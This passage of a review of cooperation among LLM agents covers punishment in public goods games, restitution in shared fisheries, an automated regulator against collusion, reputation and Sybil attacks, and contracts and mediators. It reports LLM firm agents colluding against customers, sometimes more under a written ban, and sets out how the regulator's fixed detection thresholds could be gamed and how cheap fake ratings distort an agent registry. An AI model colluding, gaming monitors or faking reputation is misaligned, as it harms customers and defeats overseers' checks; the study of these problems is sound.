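In the seven-agent public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by withholding all 20. Each token that another agent spends on punishment takes three from the offender. Five punishment tokens remove only 15, so the other agents must spend six to make withholding unprofitable. If they notice only half of all offences, they must spend 11 each time they catch one.

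If the free-rider had contributed its 20 tokens, each of the other six agents would have received about 4.6. An agent that spent all six punishment tokens itself would recover them in two rounds if the free-rider contributed from then on. But an agent that spent nothing would receive the same 4.6 a round. Each of the six would therefore rather have another agent pay for the punishment, and if they all wait for someone else to do it, the free-rider goes unpunished.

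Punishment also makes the group poorer. The punishers lose six tokens and the target loses 18, for a total of 24, while one round of free-riding loses the group only 12. The punishment must therefore prevent two further rounds of free-riding for the group to break even. The group loses nothing when the threat of punishment is enough to deter free-riding, but a program that always defects will make the others carry out the threat every round.

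Spending six tokens on punishment deters a free-rider only if it compares its payoff with what it would have earned by contributing. The punishment leaves it with about 29.4 tokens instead of the 32 it would have earned by contributing, but the six agents that contributed and punished it have only 26.4 each. A user who copies the most successful agent, as in the simulation by Willis and colleagues, would still copy the free-rider. The six would have to spend eight tokens between them to push its payoff below their own.

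### How people use the power to punish

People often pay to punish. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk and colleagues let participants in a public goods game choose each round between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without sanctions. Many preferred the group without sanctions at first, but by the final rounds 92.9% had chosen the group with them, where contributions came close to the maximum. Members of that group used punishment more than reward, by a ratio of 1.66 to 1.

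People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free-riders. Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran a public goods game in 16 cities and reported in 2008 that some participants paid to punish people who had contributed more than they had. This antisocial punishment was rare in some cities and common in others, and where it was common, the option to punish did little to raise contributions. One likely motive is revenge by free-riders on those they suspect of punishing them.

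Talking first seems to make punishment more useful. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested communication and fines separately and together in a laboratory commons. Groups that could fine each other but not talk lost much of what they gained to fines and fees. Groups that talked and adopted their own system of fines did much better, and seldom had to use it. Dante, in *Behavior in Silico*, rebuilt this experiment with language-model agents and reproduced its central results, but most other tests of punishment among LLM agents have gone less well.

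### Models that prefer to reward

The largest early test, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, used the design of Gürerk and colleagues. Seven copies of one model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. Agents in the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens on punishing or rewarding other members. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token. The agents could not communicate, and the experimenters reshuffled their names every round, so no agent could build a reputation or recognize an offender from an earlier round.

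Each group had its own pool, so a free-rider that avoided the group with sanctions also gave up a share of that group's contributions. The design therefore excluded free-riders as well as letting members punish them.

The table compares the models with the people in the 2006 study. An agent would have earned 52 tokens a round if everyone had contributed everything, and 40 if nobody had contributed anything or rewarded or punished anyone. The o1-preview and o3-mini (high) figures each come from a single run.

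| | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
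| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini (low) | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The four conventional models at the top of the table became more cooperative over time or stayed cooperative. Groups running the reasoning model o1-mini gradually left the group with sanctions and ended up contributing nothing. The low and medium settings of o3-mini kept contributing around half their tokens, whatever the others did, while o1-preview and the high setting swung between cooperation and defection. When explaining their choices, cooperative agents appealed to the good of the group far more often than defecting agents, which tended to cite the Nash equilibrium or the advantages of free-riding. For Llama and o1-mini, the broad pattern held under changes to the game's parameters and a differently worded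 prompt.

Every model rewarded more than it punished, while people did the opposite. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, but each punishment token destroys four in total. GPT-4o's agents almost never punished, and their payoff was within 0.2 tokens of what their contributions alone would have produced. Based on contributions alone, the agents running o3-mini at its high setting should have earned about 47.5 tokens a round. They earned 37, less than if they had all contributed nothing and neither rewarded nor punished each other. Punishment must have caused the loss, because the 47.5 figure already accounts for contributions and rewards don't change the total.

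As an incentive, though, rewards are much more demanding. An agent gains 15.4 tokens by withholding everything, so to cancel that gain the others would have to give every contributor 16 reward tokens in every round. If all seven agents gave out 16 tokens and received 16, nobody would be worse off, but an agent that kept its own 16 and still received 16 from the others would gain far more than one that avoided punishing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understood deterrence, since the models may simply have favoured friendly interactions. The conventional models' groups had no free-riders, so the experiment never tested whether rewards could deter free-riding.

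### What later tests found

Tests suggest that letting agents punish can reduce contributions. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared groups of LLM agents with people in several classic experiments. In the public goods game, first-round contributions were close to the human level for eight of 11 models, but later behaviour did not resemble that of people. Costly punishment raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible.

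Contributions fell most among the models that punished most, with a correlation of −0.84, and stayed level only for the two models that never punished. Falling contributions could have provoked the punishment, so the correlation alone does not show that punishment did harm. Stronger evidence comes from the four models that contributed less when punishment was available than when it was not.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found that punishment slightly reduced contributions at every model size it tested. Agents that contributed more received more punishment, as people did in cities where antisocial punishment was common. Revenge doesn't seem to explain this, because the amount of punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the amount it gave in the next. Whatever the reason, an agent that expects to lose tokens for contributing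 has an incentive to stop.

These results cast doubt on whether giving LLM agents the power to fine each other will work as it does with humans. Agents also don't often ask for that power. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents that discussed and wrote their own rules never proposed costly peer punishment in 30 runs, though they did propose penalties for an overseer or the software to apply. Rehm found that agents could write laws that would have saved their group by removing members, then vote those laws down. Ng and Shen set out to test, among other questions, whether traders in a market will pay to punish cheats.

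### Punishment, imitation and a shared rule

In the public goods experiments, agents were told exactly how contributions and sanctions affected their payoffs. Real users of a resource often have to learn this from experience. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) simulated a fishery in which agents were not given this information. Each round, an agent chose how much effort to put into fishing and had to consume a fixed amount, and it starved if it ran out. It could pay to punish another agent. It also learned how a few randomly chosen others had done, and could propose a rule for the whole group and vote on the proposals.

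The researchers first ran the fishery with ten simple programs instead of language models. The programs inspected one another at random and sometimes punished those that exceeded the group's catch limit. When the researchers disabled punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation fell and the fish stock ran down faster. When fish multiplied at a moderate rate, larger penalties generally helped the group survive, but the benefit was not proportional to the size of the penalty.

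The experimenters then used seven language models and gave each agent either an altruistic starting belief, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible while fish were abundant. They ran each combination ten times. Each run lasted up to 50 rounds but ended early if the fish ran out or an agent starved.

In the harsh environment, where fish multiplied slowly, altruistic groups running the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) survived longer than selfish ones. Smaller models failed early whether they started out altruistic or selfish. Where fish multiplied quickly, selfish groups of smaller models often outlasted altruistic ones, because altruists sometimes caught too little and starved while fish were plentiful. DeepSeek-R1 lasted longest there, often reaching the 50-round limit. It adjusted its catch as conditions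 changed, while GPT-4o barely changed its targets.

Gupta and colleagues also tested three of the models without imitation, without voting, and without either. Averaged over all starting beliefs and both environments, groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds, groups with only imitation 17.6, and groups with only voting 27.1. Selfish groups with only voting lasted 38.2 rounds on average, and sometimes did better than selfish groups with both. An agent that copies whoever has the most fish will often copy an overfisher, whereas agents that vote have to consider what everyone should take. But GPT-4o's groups lasted only 16.7 rounds with voting alone.

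The researchers did not run the language models with punishment switched off, so its effect there is unknown. The evidence that punishment mattered comes from programs that always punished at the rate set for them and could not leave punishing to others.

### Giving the fish back

*Restitution Over Deterrence*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested a sanction that repairs the damage, which a fine does not. One greedy outsider joined a group of LLM agents fishing in a shared lake. When the group had only social pressure to use against the outsider, the fish stock fell to zero within two or three rounds, although groups running Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider through conversation. When the group could vote by majority to return the outsider's catch to the stock immediately, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families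 of models. Expelling the outsider or returning the catch later worked less well.

The arithmetic of the GovSim lake suggests why. Suppose the lake holds 100 tons, four agents take 10 tons each, and the outsider takes either 30 tons or all of the remaining 60. The table gives the stock at the start of the second month.

| Response | Outsider took 30 | Outsider took 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Return the catch before the fish reproduce | 100 | 100 |
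| Return the catch after they reproduce | 90 | Collapsed |
| Expel the outsider and let it keep its catch | 60 | Collapsed |

If the fish are returned at once, they can still reproduce. A ton returned a month later makes up for only half the loss, because it would have become two tons if it had stayed in the lake. Expelling the outsider protects the fish in future months but doesn't replace those already taken. Even after the smaller raid, the remaining four could catch only ten tons in total in the second month if they wanted the lake to refill.

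Restitution also has an advantage over fines in a mixed population because it does not depend on the offender changing its behavior. A fixed program that takes 30 tons every month will keep doing so, but restitution will return the fish each month.

Restitution is weaker as a deterrent. If an agent can take 10 tons honestly or 30 greedily, and loses its whole catch when detected, taking 30 still yields more on average in the short run unless the chance of detection is at least two-thirds. A designer could add a fine to make up for missed offences, or expel repeat offenders after making them return their catch.

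Voting to return a catch requires only the effort of voting, so it removes most of the second-order free-rider problem. But a majority could also confiscate an honest agent's catch on a false accusation. The sanction also requires a resource that can be returned. A program can cancel a reservation for computing time or restore unused credits, but it can't recover electricity that an agent has already consumed.

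### Paying an outsider to enforce the rules

Peers sometimes do not want to punish an offence because it benefits all of them. Price collusion is the standard case, since the firms gain at the expense of customers, who have no say in whether anyone is punished. If a firm did punish a rival, it would more likely be for competing than for colluding.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested an outside regulator on this problem. Two LLM agents, each running a firm, repeatedly chose how much of two products to sell. They could not talk to each other, but they could see past prices, quantities and profits. The firms could raise their profits by dividing the products between them, so that each had a near-monopoly on one.

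In the market that this experiment set out to replicate, two firms could each earn about 356 more a round by colluding than by competing. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity sold. One firm could make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm had the opposite costs. If the firms compete, the equilibrium price is about 63 and each earns about 1,444 a round. If they collude, with each selling only the product it makes for 40, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800.

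The regulator was a pair of programs. The Oracle checked the public market data for four warning signs: firms changing quantities in step, quantities that stayed suspiciously alike, products dominated by one firm, and firms that specialised in one product. The Controller moved each firm up or down a published ladder, called a governance graph.

1. An active firm with a clean record gets a warning when the Oracle finds evidence of collusion. The warning has no financial cost.
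2. A firm that continues pays a fine of 35% of its profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100% for repeated offences, with a minimum of 200 dollars.
3. A persistent offender faces suspension for a fixed period, such as five rounds, during which it can sell nothing.
4. A firm can work its way back. Two consecutive rounds of healthier competition earn a credit that lowers its level of fine, and warnings and suspensions expire.

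These are graduated sanctions like those Ostrom found in lasting commons, with public rules and a record of every step. In the example above, a 35% fine would take 630 from a colluding firm, which would deter collusion if the chance of being fined were at least 56%. With a 100% fine, a 20% chance would be enough. The 200-dollar minimum alone would not deter collusion even if detection were certain.

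The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matched and mixed pairs, with 90 runs for each set of rules. Half the runs without rules ended in severe collusion. Adding a written ban on collusion to the firms' prompts only reduced that share to 44.4%, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. With the regulator, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs, and average collusion fell in all six pairings.

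The threat of fines was not enough on its own. Many firms evidently changed course only after they were penalized or saw penalties applied. The Controller took at least one enforcement action in 81 of the 90 regulated runs, and the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. Across all 90 runs, it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the evidence had not persisted long enough.

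The regulator did not necessarily make the market competitive either. The researchers scored collusion by specialisation and market concentration, two of the signs the Oracle watched for, so firms could improve their scores by dividing the market less completely. A firm could get relief from its fines only if a concentration index fell to 0.65 or below. A product reaches that level when one firm sells 77% of it, compared with about 64% under competition in the example above. Nearly half the regulated runs ended in the mild category and another 28% in the moderate one. Total profits fell by 16%, but part of that drop may come from the fines themselves rather than from lower prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds, and propose testing the system against agents that try to.

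An outside regulator spares agents the decision to punish, but someone still has to fund the regulator. The Oracle costs little to run because it applies fixed formulas to public data. Checking on agents whose behaviour is hidden would cost more, and in the simulation by Pitt and colleagues, inspections alone could empty the pool. Members could pay into a fund in advance, but each would prefer to be protected without paying. Karl Sigmund and colleagues showed in a 2010 model that such a fund could displace peer punishment if it also penalised those who did not pay into it. Software can enforce payment more easily than a village can, by collecting the fee from every agent before granting access to the resource.

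## Can reputation sustain cooperation among AI agents?

Reputation can let agents punish a known cheat by refusing to deal with it. Refusing takes almost no resources, and the agent keeps whatever it would have put into the deal. Reputation also lets agents that will never meet again hold each other to account, through what game theorists call indirect reciprocity. An agent helps another because third parties will then be more likely to help the helper.

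The standard model is the donation game. Each round pairs agents at random and makes one agent in each pair the donor. The donor can give its partner a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself, or do nothing. Everyone gains if all donors give, but each donor saves c by refusing, and its partner will probably never have the chance to reciprocate.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1998 that agents can sustain giving by helping only those with a good record, provided that

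q × b > c,

where q is the probability that a donor knows its partner's record. Suppose that help costs 1 and is worth 3. A donor that refuses a deserving partner saves 1. When it next needs help, the new donor will know about the refusal with probability q and withhold 3, so refusing costs 3q on average. Giving therefore pays if q is above one-third. If help is worth only 1.5, q must be above two-thirds.

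The condition is harder to meet in large populations. In a market of 1,000 agents where each knows the records of 50 others, q is about 5%, so the recipient must gain more than 20 times what the helper gives up.

### Judging those who refuse

The simplest record is an image score, which rises when an agent helps and falls when it refuses to. With this score, an agent that refuses to help a defector harms its own reputation, but helping defectors erodes cooperation, a dilemma Roberts (2015) describes in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*.

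Suppose help is again worth 3 and donors look only at a partner's last action. Agent A has refused someone without cause, and agent B must decide whether to help A. Refusing saves B 1, but the next donor may see only that B refused, so B loses 3q on average. If q is above one-third, B does better to help A. The condition that makes a good record worth having therefore also leaves an agent worse off for punishing a defector. If B refuses anyway, others may refuse B and lose their own good records.

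Agents can avoid this by using second-order information (whom a donor refused), as in the good-standing rule from the proof by Tewolde and colleagues. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* describes the four most common rules for assigning standing. Under all four, a donor who helps a partner in good standing earns good standing, and a donor who refuses one earns bad standing. The rules differ in how they judge a donor whose partner is in bad standing.

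| Rule | Donor helps a bad partner | Donor refuses a bad partner |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Under simple standing, B can refuse to help A, save 1 and keep its good reputation. Stern judging penalises B for helping A, so it also acts against second-order free-riders, which in this game are agents that help everyone.

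Both rules belong to the "leading eight", a set that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified in the 2000s. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* explains that these eight rules produce almost full cooperation when errors are rare, and that an agent that departs from them does worse.

That result assumes that everyone agrees on who is in good standing. If an observer misses A's offence, B's justified refusal looks like an offence too. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a 2018 analysis by Christian Hilbe and colleagues, in which the leading eight could become unstable when agents had private, incomplete information. AI agents could avoid such disagreements by sharing one public record, but an agent that falsified it would mislead everybody.

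### Reputation among language models

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether LLM agents would develop rules like these on their own. Twelve agents started with ten units each and played 12 rounds of a donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No pair met twice. Donors saw what their partner had last given and to whom, what that earlier recipient had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

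The six richest agents then survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations. This roughly models users replacing agents that do badly with imitations of those that do well.

Each population used a single model. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. But cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs. In those two, first-generation agents gave away 44% and 47% of their resources on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may need a minimum level of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

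When donors could see only their partner's last action, Claude's improvement was smaller and Gemini's disappeared. This fits the theory that second-order information matters, but agents could also learn more from the longer record about how generous the population was. These models are now old, but it is probably still true that the same reputation system can work with one model and fail with another.

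Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, studied a mixed population of ten selfish and ten altruistic agents, all running GPT-4o mini. Their system, RepuNet, works as follows:

1. After an encounter, each agent writes a short description of its partner's reputation and gives it a score from −1 to 1. It also assesses its own reputation.
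2. An agent that feels strongly about the encounter can gossip about its partner to a listener of its choice.
3. The listener judges how credible the gossip is, partly from the gossiper's own reputation, and updates its opinion.
4. Agents decide whether to keep or cut their links to each other, which determines whom they are willing to deal with in future.

The experimenters tried this in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game in which one agent could break its promise to share the proceeds. The table shows the average cooperation rate over the last five rounds.

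| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Avoidance of selfish agents cannot fully explain the high rate of cooperation in the energy-saving programme, because every agent decided for itself whether to join. If 85% of the 20 agents took part on average, at least seven of the ten selfish agents must have joined on average.

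It is less clear why the agents changed. The system made them reflect on how others saw them, which may have encouraged good behaviour even without the threat of losing partners. The experiment did not separate this effect from that of the scores agents gave each other. Gossip added only two to four percentage points. In the energy-saving programme, about 90% of gossip was positive, so agents did little to warn each other about free-riders.

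Gossip mattered much more in an experiment where agents had no other way to learn about strangers. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) told every agent to pursue its own interest in a donation game with no fixed end. Recipients could publicly praise or criticise donors in one of five tones. Six of the eight models tested never gave anything without these messages. When recipients could send them, five models gave at least 94% of the time and the other three gave between 60% and 73% of the time.

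The reasoning models mostly refused to give when they knew which round would be last, as game theory predicts. They therefore seem to respond to incentives rather than to dislike cooperation. This may help explain why some reasoning models free-rode in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where agents could not build a reputation.

Zhu and colleagues also added hostile agents. When one agent always defected and said nothing, the others gave it less and less as reports about it spread. In another test, two defectors praised each other and made false accusations against everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two defectors, partly because they checked the gossip against their own experience.

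Reputation does not fully replace a lasting relationship, though. Tewolde and colleagues found that agents cooperated less with a series of new partners whose records they could see than with one partner they met repeatedly.

### New names and false names

The agents in these experiments kept their names, so a bad record stayed with the agent that earned it. On an open network, an agent can escape a bad record by taking a new name, which is known as whitewashing.

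An agent with a bad reputation could gain by registering again under a new name. In the market that Ng and Shen simulated, every trader starts with a reputation score of 1. After each trade, the new score is 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the trader delivered. A trader that cheats five times in a row falls to 0.59 and needs 20 honest trades to climb back above 0.95. If it could re-register, it would return to 1 immediately and rank above any trader that had ever failed to deliver.

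A community can protect itself by giving newcomers a low score instead, but this also harms honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved that this harm is largely unavoidable. In their model, players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After every period, some players leave and the same number join.

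Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues". In a simple version, an established player defects against a newcomer, and the newcomer cooperates anyway, getting −1 instead of 1. An established player can gain 1 by cheating another, but if it then changes its name, it becomes a newcomer and gets 2 less in the next period. Cheating therefore brings no expected gain to players with at least an even chance of still being there in that period.

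The dues transfer payoff from new players to established ones, and they also reduce the total. A newcomer and an established player earn a combined payoff of 1 instead of 2. If 5% of players are new in each period, about 9.5% of pairs contain exactly one newcomer, so the population loses nearly 5% of what full cooperation would produce.

Distrusting newcomers only after an established player has misbehaved would be gentler, but it would rarely spare them, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake or causes trouble in almost every period. Friedman and Resnick proved that under these conditions no equilibrium produces substantially more cooperation than distrusting all newcomers.

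In a Sybil attack, one actor pretends to be many different actors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of an agent that uses three false identities to report good experiences with a fourth. It also notes that security researchers could trace the 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people. Each person had nearly 90 agents on average, though owning many agents is not an attack in itself.

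ERC-8004, a public registry for AI agents, shows how badly a reputation system can go wrong. It launched in January 2026 and runs on several blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the registry on three of these blockchains up to mid-May. An owner cannot rate its own agent from the account that registered it, but it can open another account and rate the agent from that one. Reviewers do not have to show that they have used the agent.

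| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's average above 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded from the same source. This evidence is only suggestive, since unrelated people could have withdrawn money from the same exchange. But many of the linked accounts also gave long lists of agents similar scores and the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

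Even if the registry capped ratings at 100, buying a good average would be cheap. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of perfect ratings needed to raise the average to a target t is

n × (t − m) / (100 − t).

An agent with ten ratings averaging 70 needs 20 perfect ones to reach 90, and posting them would cost about five cents on Base. The registry also accepts almost any number as a rating, so a single rating of −700 would reduce the same agent's average to about zero. Using the median instead would limit the effect of one extreme rating, but a large number of false ratings could still distort it.

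The registry's designers warned against using the raw average and expected other services to filter the reviews. The system the designers had in mind for rating reviewers did not yet exist when Xiong and colleagues studied the registry.

### The same name with a different model

A person's record helps predict their behavior partly because people change slowly. But the owner of an AI agent can replace its model, instructions or tools overnight and keep its name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists model swapping, where an agent starts running an altered or malicious model, among the main threats to agent identity. ERC-8004 also lets owners sell an identity along with its ratings, so a dishonest buyer can acquire a good record without having behaved well.

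A reputation helps others predict how an agent will behave, and it gives somebody a reason to behave well. Changing the model can weaken the first effect without removing the second. If an owner replaces a reliable model with a cheaper one after 500 good trades, those trades are little help in predicting what the new model will do, but the owner still has a reason to protect a valuable name. An owner who is about to leave the market no longer has that reason.

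Keeping two records would make sense, one for the owner and one for the current version of the agent. The owner's record would continue through every update, so nobody could erase an offence by changing models. The version's record would start again with each update, and users could be cautious until it had some history. This would slightly disadvantage honest owners who upgraded, and it would work only if somebody could verify which model was running.

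Giving more weight to recent behaviour is simpler. Suppose the replacement model cheats in half its trades. A plain average over the agent's whole history would take about 125 trades to fall from 100% to 90%. The score that Ng and Shen used would typically fall below 0.9 after three trades. But a score that falls quickly also recovers quickly, which helps agents that build a good name, exploit it and rebuild it. Ng and Shen's score also ignores the size of a trade, so an agent could earn its reputation on small trades and cheat on a large one.

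### Who pays for reliable identities?

An entry fee deters whitewashing and Sybil attacks because the attacker has to pay again for every name. To deter whitewashing, the fee must exceed what an agent can gain by cheating before others find out. If that gain is $20, an honest newcomer expecting to earn $100 can still profit after paying the fee, but one expecting to earn $10 will stay away. Friedman and Resnick point out that fees let a community trust newcomers immediately but exclude those with little to gain. In the payment data that Xiong and colleagues examined, the median agent on Base had received only 70 cents in total, so even a one-dollar fee could exclude many small agents. A refundable deposit would cost honest agents less, but they would still need the money up front.

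Another approach is to tie each agent to a responsible person or company. Sanctions can then carry over to the owner's other agents, and all the copies an owner runs can share one record. Honest newcomers have to prove who they are, which takes time and requires them to give up some privacy, and people without accepted documents may be unable to join.

Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to keep most of the privacy. A trusted provider checks each person once and issues them a single pseudonym for each community, not visibly linked to their real name. Members cannot get a second pseudonym, so they cannot shed a bad record, and newcomers no longer need to pay dues. But an honest beginner who makes a serious mistake cannot start again either. For AI agents, the scheme would also need a rule for companies, since one person could set up several.

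Portable records help agents that are new to a marketplace but have worked elsewhere. They don't help an agent that has never worked anywhere, and may put it at a further disadvantage if its competitors all arrive with references. An owner could also transfer only the good records, unless every marketplace can recognise that owner. For portable records to be useful, scores must also mean the same thing in different places. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation across blockchains in the scores of agents registered on more than one.

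Newer systems are designed to limit what fake identities can achieve, on the assumption that they will exist. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rate sellers using the payments that connect them to providers a buyer already trusts, so praise from unconnected accounts does not affect the ratings. They used records of 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million in total, and simulated attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see. Manipulating the ratings cost attackers 20% of what those buyers spent and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that recommends sellers based on similar buyers' choices.

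*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits the losses directly. Agents extend each other a fixed amount of trust, and each payment uses up some of it. If honest agents have extended a total of $50 of trust to an attacker's accounts, they can have at most $50 at risk, however many other accounts the attacker creates. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. But an honest newcomer at first looks just like a fake identity, and it cannot receive payments through the network until an established agent takes the risk of extending it trust.

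## Do contracts and mediators work better?

Contracts and mediators can protect agents that know nothing about each other, because neither depends on a record of past behaviour. They also act before anyone cheats, whereas a sanction comes afterwards. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, the contract makes a player that defects against a cooperator pay the cooperator 2 units. The table compares payoffs with and without that contract, listing the row player's first.

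| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect, no contract | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Defect, with contract | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Any payment above 1 would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, because defecting gains exactly one unit in the original game.

A mediator makes moves for the players who delegate to it, without changing the payoffs. Suppose its published plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player that delegates alone. Each player can now cooperate, defect or delegate, and the table shows the resulting payoffs.

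| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating to the mediator never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the other player delegates too. Delegating is safe because the mediator commits to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the mediator always cooperated, a lone delegator would earn 0 against a defector.

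The contract gives a stronger incentive to cooperate than the mediator does. Once the contract is in force, cooperating yields one unit more than defecting, even against a defector. Delegating to the mediator yields more than defecting only if the other player also delegates, and otherwise yields the same. An agent that doubts its partner therefore has little reason to delegate, though doing so would not lower its payoff.

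### Early results with learning agents

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, added contracts to games between reinforcement learning agents. One agent proposes a contract and any other agent can veto it. If they all accept, they can still act as they like, but the contract changes each agent's reward. The researchers proved that if the agents can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximizes the group's total reward. This result is stronger than the theorem by Tewolde and colleagues, which leaves universal defection as another possible equilibrium.

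The stronger result depends on a single proposer, which can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer and keep the entire gain. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two cooperators get 4 in total, and a player that refuses the contract can expect 1 from mutual defection. The proposer can therefore charge the other player 1 for signing and end with 3, leaving the other with 1, the same as if it had refused. A designer could limit these payments to make the outcome fairer, but this may reduce the total. Allowing several agents to propose contracts can also bring back equilibria in which the group does worse.

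Christoffersen and colleagues then trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In Harvest, the contract charged agents for eating apples in sparse patches. In Clean Up, it made the other agents pay an agent for each piece of waste it removed. In a traffic game, an ambulance could pay the cars ahead to let it through. Groups with contracts nearly always earned more than groups whose agents learned separately or could only give each other voluntary gifts. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who had so much space that they hardly faced a dilemma.

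Agents had trouble learning to use contracts in the more complex worlds. In Clean Up with four or eight agents, a standard learning method did poorly, possibly because the agents had to judge contracts before they knew how to behave under them. Results improved when agents first practised under random contracts and only then learned which ones to propose and accept. But the researchers had designed the contracts by hand, and the agents chose only a number, such as the payment for removing a piece of waste. The agents also could not break a contract, because the game applied the payments automatically.

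A mediator's treatment of agents that stay out can determine whether any agents join. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) tested this with two learning agents in Clean Up, who could hand over all their moves to a mediator at the start of a game. If both did, the mediator played a cooperative strategy for them. If only one did, one version of the mediator let both agents play as they would have anyway, and the agents learned to delegate every time. Another version punished the agent that stayed out, and the agents never learned to delegate. When an agent did delegate, it was usually the only one, and the punishment left both agents with low rewards.

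A mediator that maximizes only the group's total reward can also fail to attract agents. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that agents may refuse to join if the mediator neglects their own interests, or may stay out to exploit those that have joined.

### Six language models, four games

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation among LLM agents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Under most of the institutions, every combination of models played each game three times. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points, so any cooperation had to come from the incentives or from the models' own tendencies.

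Three of the four games were the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Both would earn 5 by naming 5, but either could earn 6 by naming 4 while the other names 5. The same incentive to undercut applies at each lower price until both name 2.

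The fourth game is a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. If the first invests and the second shares, both get 10. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, the first gets nothing and the second gets 20. If the first doesn't invest and the second doesn't share, each gets 4.

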